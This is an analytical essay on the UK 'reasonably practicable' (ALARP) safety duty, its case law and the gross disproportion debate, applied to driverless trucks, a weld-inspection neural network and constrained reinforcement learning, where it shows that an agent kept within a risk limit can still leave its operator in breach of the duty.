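According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, the dissenters, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought that employers should have realised by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, and that ear protection would not have been inordinately expensive. They have a point, since the code the employers relied on contained that warning. The majority answered that an ordinary employer need not question a limit that government experts had chosen with the warning in mind. Lord Dyson, one of the majority, added that following a code is not always a defence, because industry lobbying may have lowered the code's standards, for instance, or the code may have fallen behind the science.

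The trial judge treated two better-informed groups, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, less leniently. By early 1983 both understood that noise between 85 and 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing, and Courtaulds' own legal department and medical officer had recommended ear protectors at those levels. The judge therefore dated their duty to act five years before that of other employers. He admitted that it was "not attractive" to treat companies with safety departments more harshly than "those who wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance had doubts too, because he thought the companies had learned nothing new and had only formed a stricter view of the same facts. But the judge's date stood, so the less informed employers still had five more years to act, even though constructive knowledge reduces the advantage of ignorance.

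Baker was a civil claim under an older statute, so it is only an indirect guide to the 1974 Act. Lord Mance criticised the Court of Appeal for saying that costs must be substantially disproportionate before they excuse an employer, calling this an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the gross disproportion test from Edwards, but the Supreme Court did not need to settle the matter, and HSE still applies that test.

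### Who has to prove it

In a prosecution, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The prosecution must first prove its own part of the case beyond reasonable doubt.

In R v Chargot, the House of Lords explained what that part is. Shaun Riley died in January 2003 while operating a dumper truck on a construction site. The exact cause was never established, according to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that he was not wearing a seat belt and that nobody had provided training or carried out a risk assessment. A jury convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director, who was fined £75,000. They appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to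 identify exactly what they had done wrong.

The Lords dismissed the appeals in December 2008. Because sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result, the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve it. Lord Hope said that where someone has been injured at work, "the facts will speak for themselves", but that in some section 3 cases the prosecution may also have to show how the business affected the injured person. If nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must identify the risk and prove that people were exposed to it.

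Lord Hope cited R v Porter as an example of a danger too slight to count. The Court of Appeal had set aside a headmaster's conviction over a pupil's fall from a playground step. The school had not exposed the child to a real risk, so the headmaster had nothing to justify.

Whether an accident was foreseeable matters mainly at the second stage, when the accused tries to show that nothing more was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal said so in the electric gate case, where it described a risk as a danger that exists whether or not anyone appreciates it. It softened this position in 2011, in the Tangerine and Veolia appeals. There it accepted that a danger must be foreseeable to count as a risk, but held that nobody need have foreseen exactly how the accident happened. Local Government Lawyer notes that these appeals were still waiting to be heard when the Supreme Court decided Baker.

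Criminal law rarely makes the accused prove their case, because a jury may then convict someone while still having a reasonable doubt. The Court of Appeal acknowledged this in R v Davies, where a reversing digger had crushed a plant-hire firm's subcontractor. It thought section 40, which puts this burden on employers, was justified because they choose to enter regulated work and know best what they did about safety. If the prosecution had to prove what was reasonably practicable, the trial would focus on the inspector's proposals instead of the employer's decisions.

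One reason for the decision in Davies was that the defendant could not go to prison. Parliament has since introduced prison sentences. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), a nursing home company and its director, facing trial after a resident died of scalds from a bath, argued that Davies was wrong. The Court of Appeal refused them permission to appeal. The House of Lords had already approved Davies in Chargot, knowing of the tougher sentences.

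The argument that employers know the facts is less convincing when the employer has bought a trained policy, since the supplier may be the only one who knows which situations the training covered. Section 40 makes no exception for this, so a hospital has another reason to ask for test results before it deploys its robots.

### When the question reopens

An assessment that was right when the employer made it can become wrong even if nothing changes in the workplace. Researchers may discover that a substance is more harmful than they thought, or a safety device may fall to a tenth of its old price. Kevin Bampton, chief executive of the British Occupational Hygiene Society, tells employers in his slides *ALARP* that they have a continuing duty to review both their risks and the possible measures. He adds that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

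HSE agrees that duty holders should review the available controls "from time to time", but says it is a fallacy that they must continually raise their standards, because each new control still has to pass the test of gross disproportion. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older plant up to modern standards, though a partial upgrade may be. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people believed, HSE should accept weaker controls, provided the risk is still ALARP.

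The allowance for old plant may matter less for software. Replacing the brakes on 50 trucks costs roughly 50 times as much as replacing them on one, but a developer that has retrained a policy can copy it to all 50 for very little. Testing the new version still costs money, and an update may introduce faults. Even so, the operator of an old fleet will often find it harder to argue that only new machines need the improvement.

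The policy itself does not carry out any such review. During training, developers usually estimate its expected cost by averaging over a number of runs, *N*, in a simulator or on recorded data:

```
estimated cost = (1/N) · Σ over runs [ Σ over steps  γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ]
```

Training compares this figure with the risk limit, *d*. The runs include only the situations the developers thought of, and *c* counts only the harm they arranged to record. If a supplier later warns its customers of a newly discovered fault, nothing in the formula changes. Someone has to add the missing situations to the runs, make sure *c* counts the collisions in them, and train the policy again.

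Some agents keep learning after deployment, but this only partly solves the problem. The objective stays the same, and if the cost signal counts collisions, the agent has nothing to learn from until one happens, whereas a duty holder who reads the warning has to act before then.

### The truck that missed crouching workers

Suppose a company runs driverless trucks in a storage yard. In January the developers train the trucks' vision system on pictures of people standing and walking. The driving policy slows a truck whenever the system detects someone. In simulation, where only collisions count toward the risk limit, the policy stays within that limit. In June the supplier reports that the vision system misses one crouching worker in 20. In September a truck hits a man who is crouching to fix a strap on a pallet.

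| Date | What the policy encodes | What the operator ought to know | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Slow down for people the vision system detects | That people in a yard crouch, and which postures the supplier tested | Ask about gaps in the tests, and take reasonably practicable precautions against them |
| June | The same | That the system misses one crouching worker in 20 | Assess the risk again, and protect people while the supplier works on a fix |
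| September, just before the injury | The same, unless someone has installed an update | Whether the interim precautions are working and whether a fix is ready | Keep the precautions in place, and install the fix if it is reasonably practicable |

The June report greatly changes the quantum of risk, even though the truck drives exactly as it did before. Suppose workers crouch in front of a truck 200 times a year, and in January the operator had good reason to believe the system missed only one person in 100,000. The operator would expect the system to miss 0.002 workers a year, or one every 500 years. At the June rate of one in 20, it should expect ten a year. Most of those ten would hear the truck and move, but the risk is still 5,000 times what the operator had assumed. A measure that was grossly disproportionate in January may therefore be plainly required in June.

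The operator may already have been in breach in January. People in storage yards often crouch to check a tyre or pick something up, and asking the supplier whether it had tested for this would have taken little effort. Unlike Mrs Baker's employers, the operator may have no official code to rely on. If an ordinary, careful operator would have asked, this one should have known about the problem before it actually found out from the June report.

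How quickly the operator must act after June depends on the measure. The judge in Baker gave employers two years to organise ear protection, and the Court of Appeal would have given them six to nine months. Retraining and testing a vision system might reasonably take until the autumn, but lowering the trucks' top speed or closing their routes to pedestrians might take an afternoon. An operator that took neither of these quicker measures while it waited for the retrained system would find it very hard to prove in court that it could have done no more. Its position would be no better if nobody had read the supplier's email.

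The operator would be in breach from the day it should have acted. Before the injury, the prosecution would have to identify the risk, and could do so largely from the supplier's report. After the September injury, its task would be easier still. The operator could produce January's training results, but these would not show what was reasonably practicable in September.

The same injury could happen without a breach. The operator might have closed the routes in June, fenced them off, and fitted gates that stop every truck when they open. If a trained worker then climbed the fence for no reason anyone could explain and crouched in front of a truck, the operator could argue much as HTM did. It would still have to show that it was not reasonably practicable to build a higher fence or take some other measure that did not depend on the worker's good sense.

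Or suppose the supplier had tested crouching workers thoroughly in January and found no problem, because the fault appeared only in rare lighting that nobody had reason to suspect. If the supplier discovered the fault in October, after the injury, the prosecution could probably still prove that the trucks had exposed people to a risk, but the operator would have a good chance of proving that it could not reasonably have done more in September. It could not use the same defence for a second injury in November if it had read the October report and left the trucks running as before.

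## Is ALARP a calculation or a judgement?

Once the truck operator knows about the fault, it has to work out which precautions the law requires. It could compare the cost of each precaution with the harm that precaution would prevent, or it could start from what competent people in the industry already do. British regulators prefer the second approach and use calculation in hard cases, as one consideration among several. But the case for calculation is stronger than that ranking suggests.

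### The case for calculating

In Edwards, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must make a "computation" that weighs risk against sacrifice. But the two come in different units, so weighing them is, as HSE puts it, a bit like comparing apples and pears. Cost-benefit analysis converts both into money.

Analysts usually do this with two figures. The cost of preventing a fatality is the cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it should prevent on average. The value of preventing a fatality is what people will pay, in total, for many small reductions in risk that add up to one death fewer. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers who criticise the gross disproportion test, cite a Department for Transport value of £1.5 million. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how far the cost exceeds the benefit:

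```
disproportion factor  =                  net cost of the measure
                         ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                         expected deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality
```

Suppose a shut-off valve at a chemical works would cost £750,000 over its life and prevent 0.1 deaths on average. The cost is £7.5 million per death prevented, which gives a factor of 5.

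The main advantage of such a figure is that other people can check it. An inspector who thinks the company has underestimated the chance of a leak can change that number and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this with a manager's statement that the valve "didn't seem worth it". HSE (2004), in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, accepts that the method makes decisions more transparent and lets people compare measures consistently.

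Relying on judgement also leaves employers unsure in advance what the law requires. Elliott and Appleby quote two parliamentary committees that complained about this in 2006 and 2008, one of which feared that vague concepts would encourage excessive caution. A designer might also be able to write all of ALARP into a training objective if it were a calculation.

HSE's answer to all this is blunt: "There is no simple formula for computing what is ALARP."

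### Good practice comes first

In most cases HSE's inspectors compare what the employer does with good practice instead of weighing risk against sacrifice. Good practice means the standards of risk control that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law in that kind of case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists the sources of these standards. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight. If a prosecutor proves that an employer ignored the relevant part of a code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer complied with the law in some other way. An employer who follows the code has done enough on the matters it covers. HSE's own guidance, technical standards, guidance from trade bodies, and well-defined unwritten industry custom rank below the codes.

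HSE expects employers to apply good practice as a minimum. An employer may use a different measure if it can show that the measure controls the risk at least as well. HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice. If two or three firms adopt an expensive safeguard, HSE does not treat it as compulsory for the rest until HSE has evaluated it and recognized it as good practice.

Relying on recognized good practice still involves some calculation, because HSE considers the risks, the sacrifice, the benefits and technical feasibility before it recognizes a practice. In effect, HSE does the weighing once for everyone in the same position, so thousands of small employers who would do it badly don't have to.

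But the arrangement is only a regulator's policy. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the 1974 Act's duties on nuclear sites, explains in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that good practice has no basis in legislation. A court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive, but the court decides. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that ONR has since published a separate policy making the same point.

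Good practice can be insufficient or missing. At a site where one accident could kill many people, HSE may want more than the standard precautions, especially if the standard doesn't quite cover the site's circumstances. A new technology may have no good practice of its own, as is likely for many trained policies. The employer should then apply whatever existing good practice fits, such as rules for keeping pedestrians away from vehicles if the technology is a driverless truck.

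After that the employer has to reason from first principles. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites covered by the major-accident regulations, reduces this to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Common sense is often enough to answer the second. The employer has to take a measure that is cheap and removes much of the risk, but if the measure is expensive and barely reduces the risk, the risk is probably ALARP already.

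Cost-benefit analysis is for the remaining cases, mainly high hazards and new technologies with potentially serious consequences. Even in these cases, HSE says that it cannot be the only argument and that nobody should use it to undermine existing good practice.

### How much disproportion is gross?

The valve at the chemical works would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it costs five times what it saves. Under the Edwards test, that ratio may or may not be enough to excuse the company from fitting the valve.

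HSE has never produced an algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. There are only a few rules of thumb. The best known are figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Others come from *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors of hazardous installations.

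| Origin | Risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B inquiry | To workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | To the public, low | About 2 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | To the public, high | About 10 |
| Hazardous installations | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| Hazardous installations | At the boundary of unacceptable | At least 10 |

Under the figures for hazardous installations, the company would have to fit the valve if the risk were close to unacceptable, and probably wouldn't have to if it were close to broadly acceptable. Between the two, the guidance left the decision to professional judgement.

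The factor rises mainly with the size of the initial risk. HSE also gives more weight to accidents that could kill many people, and its inspectors could ask for more where a school or hospital stood nearby, since children and patients are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable.

The calculation also depends on uncertain estimates. HSE warned in its guidance on hazardous installations that an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the company has overestimated the frequency of leaks tenfold, the valve's true factor is 50, which is gross on any of these figures. If it has underestimated the frequency tenfold, the true factor is 0.5 and the valve would be worth buying on ordinary commercial grounds. The formula gives 5 in either case, which is the best reason not to base the decision on it alone.

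HSE therefore wants sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the assumptions and checks whether the conclusion still holds, especially when an employer uses the numbers to argue against a measure. For serious hazards with very uncertain risks, its inspectors expected the employer to take any measure that looked reasonable on its face.

Some of the inputs to the calculation are conventions. In its 2004 principles, HSE discounted future costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, reasoning that people value safety more as they grow richer. A pound of safety benefit ten years away then counts for 86p, against 71p at 3.5%. Either rate is defensible, and the choice could change the result when the ratio of cost to safety benefit is close to the limit.

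The guidance for major-accident sites assumed a factor of zero where a risk was broadly acceptable and the operator followed good practice. No further measure would then be reasonably practicable, though the operator should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. This may be a sensible way to ration inspectors' time, but it is wrong as a statement of the duty, because the duty applies however small the risk, as ONR's guide makes clear.

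HSE has withdrawn both of the major-hazard documents. HSE (2025) also says it is reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and have had only minor updates since. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. ONR's October 2025 guide still repeats the Sizewell figures, so they remain in use in the nuclear industry at least.

### Which costs count

ONR lets an operator count as sacrifice the price of the equipment, the cost of installing it and training people to use it, and the profit lost while the plant is shut. But if the plant was going to shut for maintenance anyway, the operator can count lost profit only for the extra days. HSE's inspectors also rejected costs inflated beyond what a fit-for-purpose solution needs.

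The employer must also subtract any money the measure saves it from the cost. If the valve at the chemical works would prevent £300,000 of damage to the plant, the net cost is £450,000 and the factor falls from 5 to 3. The employer must likewise deduct any risks the measure creates from its benefit. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank may protect the neighbours, but it exposes the workers who change the drums.

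Whether the employer can afford the measure is irrelevant. In *R v Howe*, a 1999 sentencing case, the Court of Appeal said that the standard of care cannot depend on a company's size or financial strength, because otherwise a small firm's employees would face more danger than a large firm's. ONR agrees, but accepts that the difficulty of prioritising and carrying out several improvements may sometimes count as time or trouble. A start-up with six months of cash left therefore owes the people around its robots as much care as a multinational does.

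Elliott and Appleby think this cannot be right for public bodies. Parliament sets the health service's budget, and in their view safety law cannot require a hospital to spend money that Parliament has not given it. They would set the threshold to fit the budget, much as the health service's assessors do when they decide which treatments are cost-effective. A porter in a poor hospital would then have less legal protection than a porter in a rich one, which is the difficulty identified in Howe.

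### Is "gross" the law?

HSE and ONR treat gross disproportion as settled law, but its support in case law is weaker than that suggests. Elliott and Appleby point out that the Court of Appeal in Edwards had too little evidence to apply the test. They add that when the House of Lords considered the same words in Marshall v Gotham, the 1954 case about the undetectable roof fault, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Reid thought an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. In Baker, Lord Mance later criticised the gross disproportion test as an "unjustified gloss".

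This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Two of the judges in Marshall did refer to Asquith's judgment. Lord Mance was speaking only for himself, and the dissenting judges in Baker referred to the gross disproportion test. An employer who relied on Lord Mance to refuse a measure with a disproportion factor of 1.5 would have to be prosecuted before the argument could be tested, and might then win on appeal.

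Elliott and Appleby are less convincing when they go further and argue that a crime should require a more serious lapse than a civil wrong, and that the prosecution has to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. They suggest valuing a prevented death at around £0.5 million in criminal cases, a third of the civil figure. An employer could then lawfully refuse a measure that cost £600,000 for each death it prevented, even though the public valued preventing that death at £1.5 million. That is a factor of 0.4, and HSE's guidance for major-accident sites regarded any factor below 1 as a bias against safety. They also overlook section 40, under which the accused has the burden of proof on this point.

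The dispute has now reached the government through nuclear power. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to speed up nuclear projects, found that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" foster a culture of risk aversion. Its final report in November 2025 recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, given the level of risk. Nail (2025) welcomed the recommendation in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. Nail's law firm had proposed substantively the same test to the Taskforce, and Nail thinks the change matters well beyond the nuclear industry.

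The government's reply was more cautious. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to define "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry, which is not the same as abolishing it, and to maintain the protection of workers and the public. The government planned to consult by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year, but no consultation seems to have appeared so far. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found in September that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway.

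### Does the test waste money or lives?

The economic argument behind the legal one is that gross disproportion makes the country less safe. If a company spends £7.5 million for each death it prevents, and society could prevent a death elsewhere for £1.5 million, the same money could have saved five people instead of one.

The weak step is the assumption that the money would go to safety elsewhere. A company that doesn't buy the valve will normally keep the £750,000 or pay it to shareholders. The objection applies much more strongly to a hospital with a fixed budget, where money spent on one precaution leaves less for other things that might save lives.

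Some bias towards safety also makes sense because the employer does the calculation and keeps the savings, while workers and neighbours bear the risk. Any errors in the estimates will probably favour the employer. A required factor of 2 or 3 allows for such errors, and for things the calculation tends to omit because nobody has a price for them.

The £1.5 million figure describes what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of a particular person's life, so another objection, that nobody should put a price on a life, misreads it. Refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the problem either, since every employer who turns down a measure has implicitly decided that it cost too much for the lives it might save.

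The complaint that averages hide disasters is harder to answer. One death a year and a hundred deaths once a century have the same expected number of deaths, but many people think the second is worse. HSE agrees that large accidents deserve more weight, but it has not found a satisfactory way to calculate how much. In its guidance for major-accident sites, HSE noted that research had questioned explicit mathematical weighting, and told inspectors to judge an operator's ALARP argument by expected deaths.

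### Reading weld X-rays

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, made a serious attempt to apply the calculating view to a machine-learning system. They asked when a company should let a neural network inspect welds, such as those in pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels. Trained inspectors look for flaws in X-ray images of welds, which can take several minutes per image.

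The network sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) or lack of penetration, where the weld metal has not filled the joint. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. Nine of its 15 errors were dangerous because it passed flawed welds as sound. Seven of those welds had porosity and two had cracks.

They then compared three options. In the manual option, an inspector reads every image, and the team assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. They admit this is unrealistic but chose it as the hardest standard for the network to beat. In the automated option, the company repairs whatever the network flags. In the hybrid option, an inspector checks the image only if the network flags cracking or lack of penetration.

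For each true state of the weld, *s*, the expected cost of an option is:

```
R(s) = Σ over outputs   Pr(output | s) × cost of the decision that the output triggers, given s
```

A manual reading costs £350 and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. If a weld with lack of penetration goes unrepaired, the cost of failure averages about £97,500 under the team's assumptions, which combine frequent leaks with occasional ruptures. A missed crack costs half as much and missed porosity a tenth. The results, in pounds per image, were:

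| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 350 | 93 | 44 |
| Cracking | 1,350 | 3,156 | 3,441 |
| Porosity | 850 | 2,424 | 2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | 3,350 | 4,502 | 4,825 |

The hybrid option is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of flaw, so the best choice depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid costs £306 less for each sound weld and, if the three kinds of flaw are equally common, an average of £1,666 more for each flawed one. The hybrid is therefore cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

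The network recognized all 60 welds with lack of penetration, yet the automated option still costs £1,152 more than manual inspection for them, which a simple accuracy score would not show. Because 60 successes don't prove that the network never fails, Di Francesco and colleagues started from the assumption that all four answers were equally likely and updated it with the test results. This leaves about a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a weld as sound. Multiplied by £97,500, that chance comes to about £1,520. Another common starting assumption would roughly halve this figure, so the calculation also depends on a judgement about which assumption to use.

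### When to stop testing

More testing would narrow that uncertainty, at a price. Di Francesco and colleagues worked out how much it could be worth by comparing two expected costs. The first is the cost of choosing the best option now. The second is the average cost if the company could learn the network's exact reliability first and choose afterwards:

```
value of testing = (cost of the best choice now) − (average cost of the best choice after testing)
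```

Testing has value only if it might change the choice. For sound welds it was worth nothing, because no likely result would have made another option cheaper. It was worth most for welds with lack of penetration, where the three options cost similar amounts. For 100 images of welds with that flaw, perfect testing would be worth up to £5,107, and real tests would be worth less.

The team then propose that the risk from the model has reached ALARP when further verification would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a factor of 1. They define ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate", without "grossly", which is close to the legal test the Taskforce wants but is not how HSE reads the law now. If a laboratory quoted £8,000 for the tests, about 1.6 times their greatest possible benefit, the company would stop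 under this rule, but the Edwards test might well still require it to go ahead.

The same change affects the choice between inspectors and the network. Suppose the failure costs all represent harm to people, and a company has 1,000 welds, 90% of them sound. The hybrid option costs about £391,000 in total and manual inspection costs £500,000, so the team's method selects the hybrid. But missed flaws account for about £180,000 of the hybrid's total. Manual inspection would prevent all of that harm for an extra £289,000 in inspection and repairs, which is again about 1.6 times the value of the harm prevented. That ratio is below every Sizewell figure, so the company would probably have to keep its inspectors.

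Giving more weight to the failure costs moves the threshold a long way:

| Factor applied to failure costs | Share of sound welds above which the hybrid is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1, as in the original analysis | 84.5% |
| 2 | About 92% |
| 3 | About 94.5% |
| 10 | About 98% |

These figures assume that the entire failure cost is harm to people. If half of it were damage to the company's own plant, that half would count as a saving, and the factor for the 1,000 welds would rise from 1.6 to about 2.2. The published costs don't separate injuries from property damage, so a company would have to separate them before using the costs in an ALARP argument.

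A larger problem is that the method chooses the cheapest of the options it is given. ONR wants the search to start with the safest option and move down only when that one is not reasonably practicable. HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations could not accept a less protective option just because it was much cheaper. If manual inspection by qualified people is the good practice for these welds, the company would also have to show that the hybrid controls the risk at least as well. On the team's own figures it doesn't, but those figures assume perfect inspectors, and it might if the team allowed for inspectors getting tired and missing things.

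The list of options is also short. In the hybrid, the inspector sees only the welds that the network has flagged as badly flawed, so nobody rechecks the ones it passed as sound, which include the dangerous mistakes. An obvious further measure is to send the inspector the images that the network passed with least confidence. That might cost little and catch most of the missed flaws, but the calculation cannot select it until someone thinks to add it. The stopping rule would not expose the gap either, because it covers only whether to buy more testing. A company could reach the point where more tests are a waste of money while a cheap and effective precaution is still available.

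Di Francesco and colleagues supplement the formula with five steps for a safety auditor, most of which concern the organization. The company should document which decisions depend on the model's output and what could go wrong, search for the sources of error and estimate them with their uncertainty, and match the amount of testing to the consequences of failure. It should put named roles in charge of development, independent validation and monitoring. Finally, it should record why it considers the remaining risk tolerable and further reduction disproportionate. They also want the company to reopen its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, whenever it retrains the model or monitoring shows an assumption no longer holds.

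They take the fourth step from banking, where regulators tightened the rules on models after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank's board is accountable for its models, which people independent of the developers have to challenge. The team acknowledge that the weld example doesn't include such a structure, but an independent reviewer would be well placed to ask why no inspector sees the welds the network has passed.

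## Can an agent keep within its risk limit while its operator breaches the duty?

An agent can keep within its risk limit while its operator breaches the duty, even when nothing malfunctions. Like the company in the weld example, the operator may never think of a cheap precaution, and training gives an agent already within its limit no lasting incentive to become safer.

### How training enforces a limit

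Many training methods enforce a limit through the multiplier, the adjustable price on harm. The usual formulation, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, uses two quantities. J_r(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

```
L(π, λ)  =  J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)
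```

The policy earns its reward and pays the multiplier, λ, for every unit by which its expected cost exceeds the risk limit, *d*. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy at the current price, and then it changes the price:

```
λ  ←  max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d))
```

α sets the size of each change. The multiplier rises when the expected cost is above *d*, so the next policy is more careful, and falls when the cost is below *d*, so the next policy takes more risk. The "max" keeps the multiplier from going below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing harm.

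While λ is positive, the agent does gain from reducing its cost, even below *d*. But the price falls for as long as the cost stays below the limit. When training settles down, the result satisfies a condition called complementary slackness:

```
λ · (J_c(π) − d)  =  0
```

The multiplier times the gap between the expected cost and *d* must be zero, so either the expected cost is exactly *d*, or the multiplier is zero and the agent behaves as it would with no limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the same result for a single fixed policy. The exact multiplier is zero if the policy's cost is below the limit and jumps to its maximum if the cost is above it.

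The best permitted policy usually has an expected cost equal to the limit, *d*. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy meets the limit but no policy with the highest overall reward does. If the best permitted policy had an expected cost below *d*, it could be mixed with a little of a policy that ignores the limit and earns more reward. The cost would rise slightly but stay within *d*, and the reward would rise too, so the original policy could not have been the best.

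### Driverless trucks in a warehouse

Suppose a company runs driverless trucks in a warehouse where 40 people work. Training can produce four policies, which differ mainly in how fast the trucks drive near people. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Expected deaths a year | Earnings a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | £1.00m |
| B | 0.010 | £1.06m |
| C | 0.020 | £1.09m |
| D | 0.040 | £1.10m |

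The operator sets the limit at 0.020 expected deaths a year. If the workers share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, which is half of HSE's upper limit for workers.

At the start of training the multiplier is zero, so the agent picks D, which earns the most. D exceeds the limit by 0.020 expected deaths. Suppose this excess adds £200,000 per expected death to the multiplier at each update. After two updates the multiplier is £400,000 and D is still slightly ahead. After the third it is £600,000, so D is worth £1.076m (£1.10m minus £24,000) and C is worth £1.078m (£1.09m minus £12,000), and the agent switches to C. C's expected deaths equal the limit, so the multiplier stops changing and training is finished.

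To apply the duty, assume that preventing a death is worth £2 million and that the disproportion factor is 3, the most that the Sizewell rule of thumb suggests for risks to workers. The operator must then accept any measure that costs up to £6 million per expected death prevented. Each step towards a slower policy is a measure:

| Change | Earnings lost a year | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value of that benefit | Ratio of cost to benefit | Required at a factor of 3? |
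|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | £10,000 | 0.020 | £40,000 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C to B | £30,000 | 0.010 | £20,000 | 1.5 | Yes |
| B to A | £60,000 | 0.005 | £10,000 | 6 | No |

On these figures the operator must run B. The agent runs C, within its limit, and the operator is in breach.

Training stopped with the multiplier at £600,000 per death, a tenth of what the duty would require the operator to pay. This was the first price the updates reached at which C beat D, not an estimate of what a life is worth. The agent would have stayed at C at any price between £0.5 million and £3 million.

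The operator has to compare the policies one step at a time. Moving straight from C to A would cost £90,000 for a benefit of £30,000, a ratio of exactly 3. An operator who looked only at that move might argue for a slightly lower factor, reject the whole change and stay at C. But the move combines a cheap improvement with an expensive one, and the duty requires the cheap one even if the operator rejects the expensive one.

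A fixed penalty would have done better here. If the designers drop the limit and charge the agent £6 million per expected death, the policies score as follows:

| Policy | Earnings | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1.00m | £0.03m | £0.97m |
| B | £1.06m | £0.06m | £1.00m |
| C | £1.09m | £0.12m | £0.97m |
| D | £1.10m | £0.24m | £0.86m |

The agent picks B, the policy that the duty requires.

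### A barrier that no policy can choose

Suppose the operator could put up a steel barrier between the trucks' main route and the packing area. It would cost £15,000 a year and cut the risk of every policy by 80%.

With the trucks running C, the barrier would prevent 0.016 deaths a year, a benefit worth £32,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.47, so the barrier would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which has no bias towards safety. None of the four policies includes the barrier, and no other policy could, because a policy only turns what the truck senses into steering, speed and braking. The £6 million penalty doesn't help, because it only changes which of the four policies the agent prefers.

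Somebody at the company may think of the barrier anyway. Suppose they install it, and because the layout has changed, the developers retrain the trucks with the limit still at 0.020. These are the choices now:

| Policy, with the barrier | Expected deaths a year | Earnings after paying for the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | £0.985m |
| B | 0.002 | £1.045m |
| C | 0.004 | £1.075m |
| D | 0.008 | £1.085m |

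Every policy is now well below the limit. The multiplier falls to zero, and the agent picks D.

Expected deaths have fallen from 0.020 to 0.008 a year, but they would have fallen to 0.004 if the developers had left the trucks on C. The agent has given up a quarter of the barrier's safety benefit to drive faster, which gains £10,000 a year. Going back from D to C would cost that £10,000 and prevent 0.004 deaths a year, worth £8,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is 1.25, so the duty requires the change. Going on from C to B would cost £30,000 for a benefit of £4,000, a ratio of 7.5, so with the barrier in place the duty requires C but not B.

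In this case the breach comes from retraining, which probably looked like routine maintenance. To avoid the breach, someone would have had to lower the risk limit when the barrier was installed.

The barrier with C also earns £15,000 more a year than B without the barrier, and causes 0.006 fewer expected deaths. An operator who carefully applied the legal test only to the four driving policies would have settled for a more dangerous and less profitable warehouse.

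### How much depends on the invented numbers

The operator's legal duty depends on the value of preventing a death and on the disproportion factor. Their product, £6 million in the example, is the most the operator must pay to prevent one expected death. Neither quantity appears in the agent's objective, so they don't affect its choices.

| Conclusion | Holds if the operator must pay, per expected death prevented |
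|---|---|
| Without the barrier, the duty requires B instead of C | At least £3m |
| Without the barrier, the duty does not require A | Less than £12m |
| The duty requires the barrier when the trucks run C | At least about £0.94m |
| With the barrier, the duty requires C instead of D | At least £2.5m |
| With the barrier, the duty does not require B | Less than £15m |

The most robust of these conclusions is that the barrier is compulsory. At £6 million per death, it would still be compulsory if it cost £96,000 a year, more than six times the assumed price.

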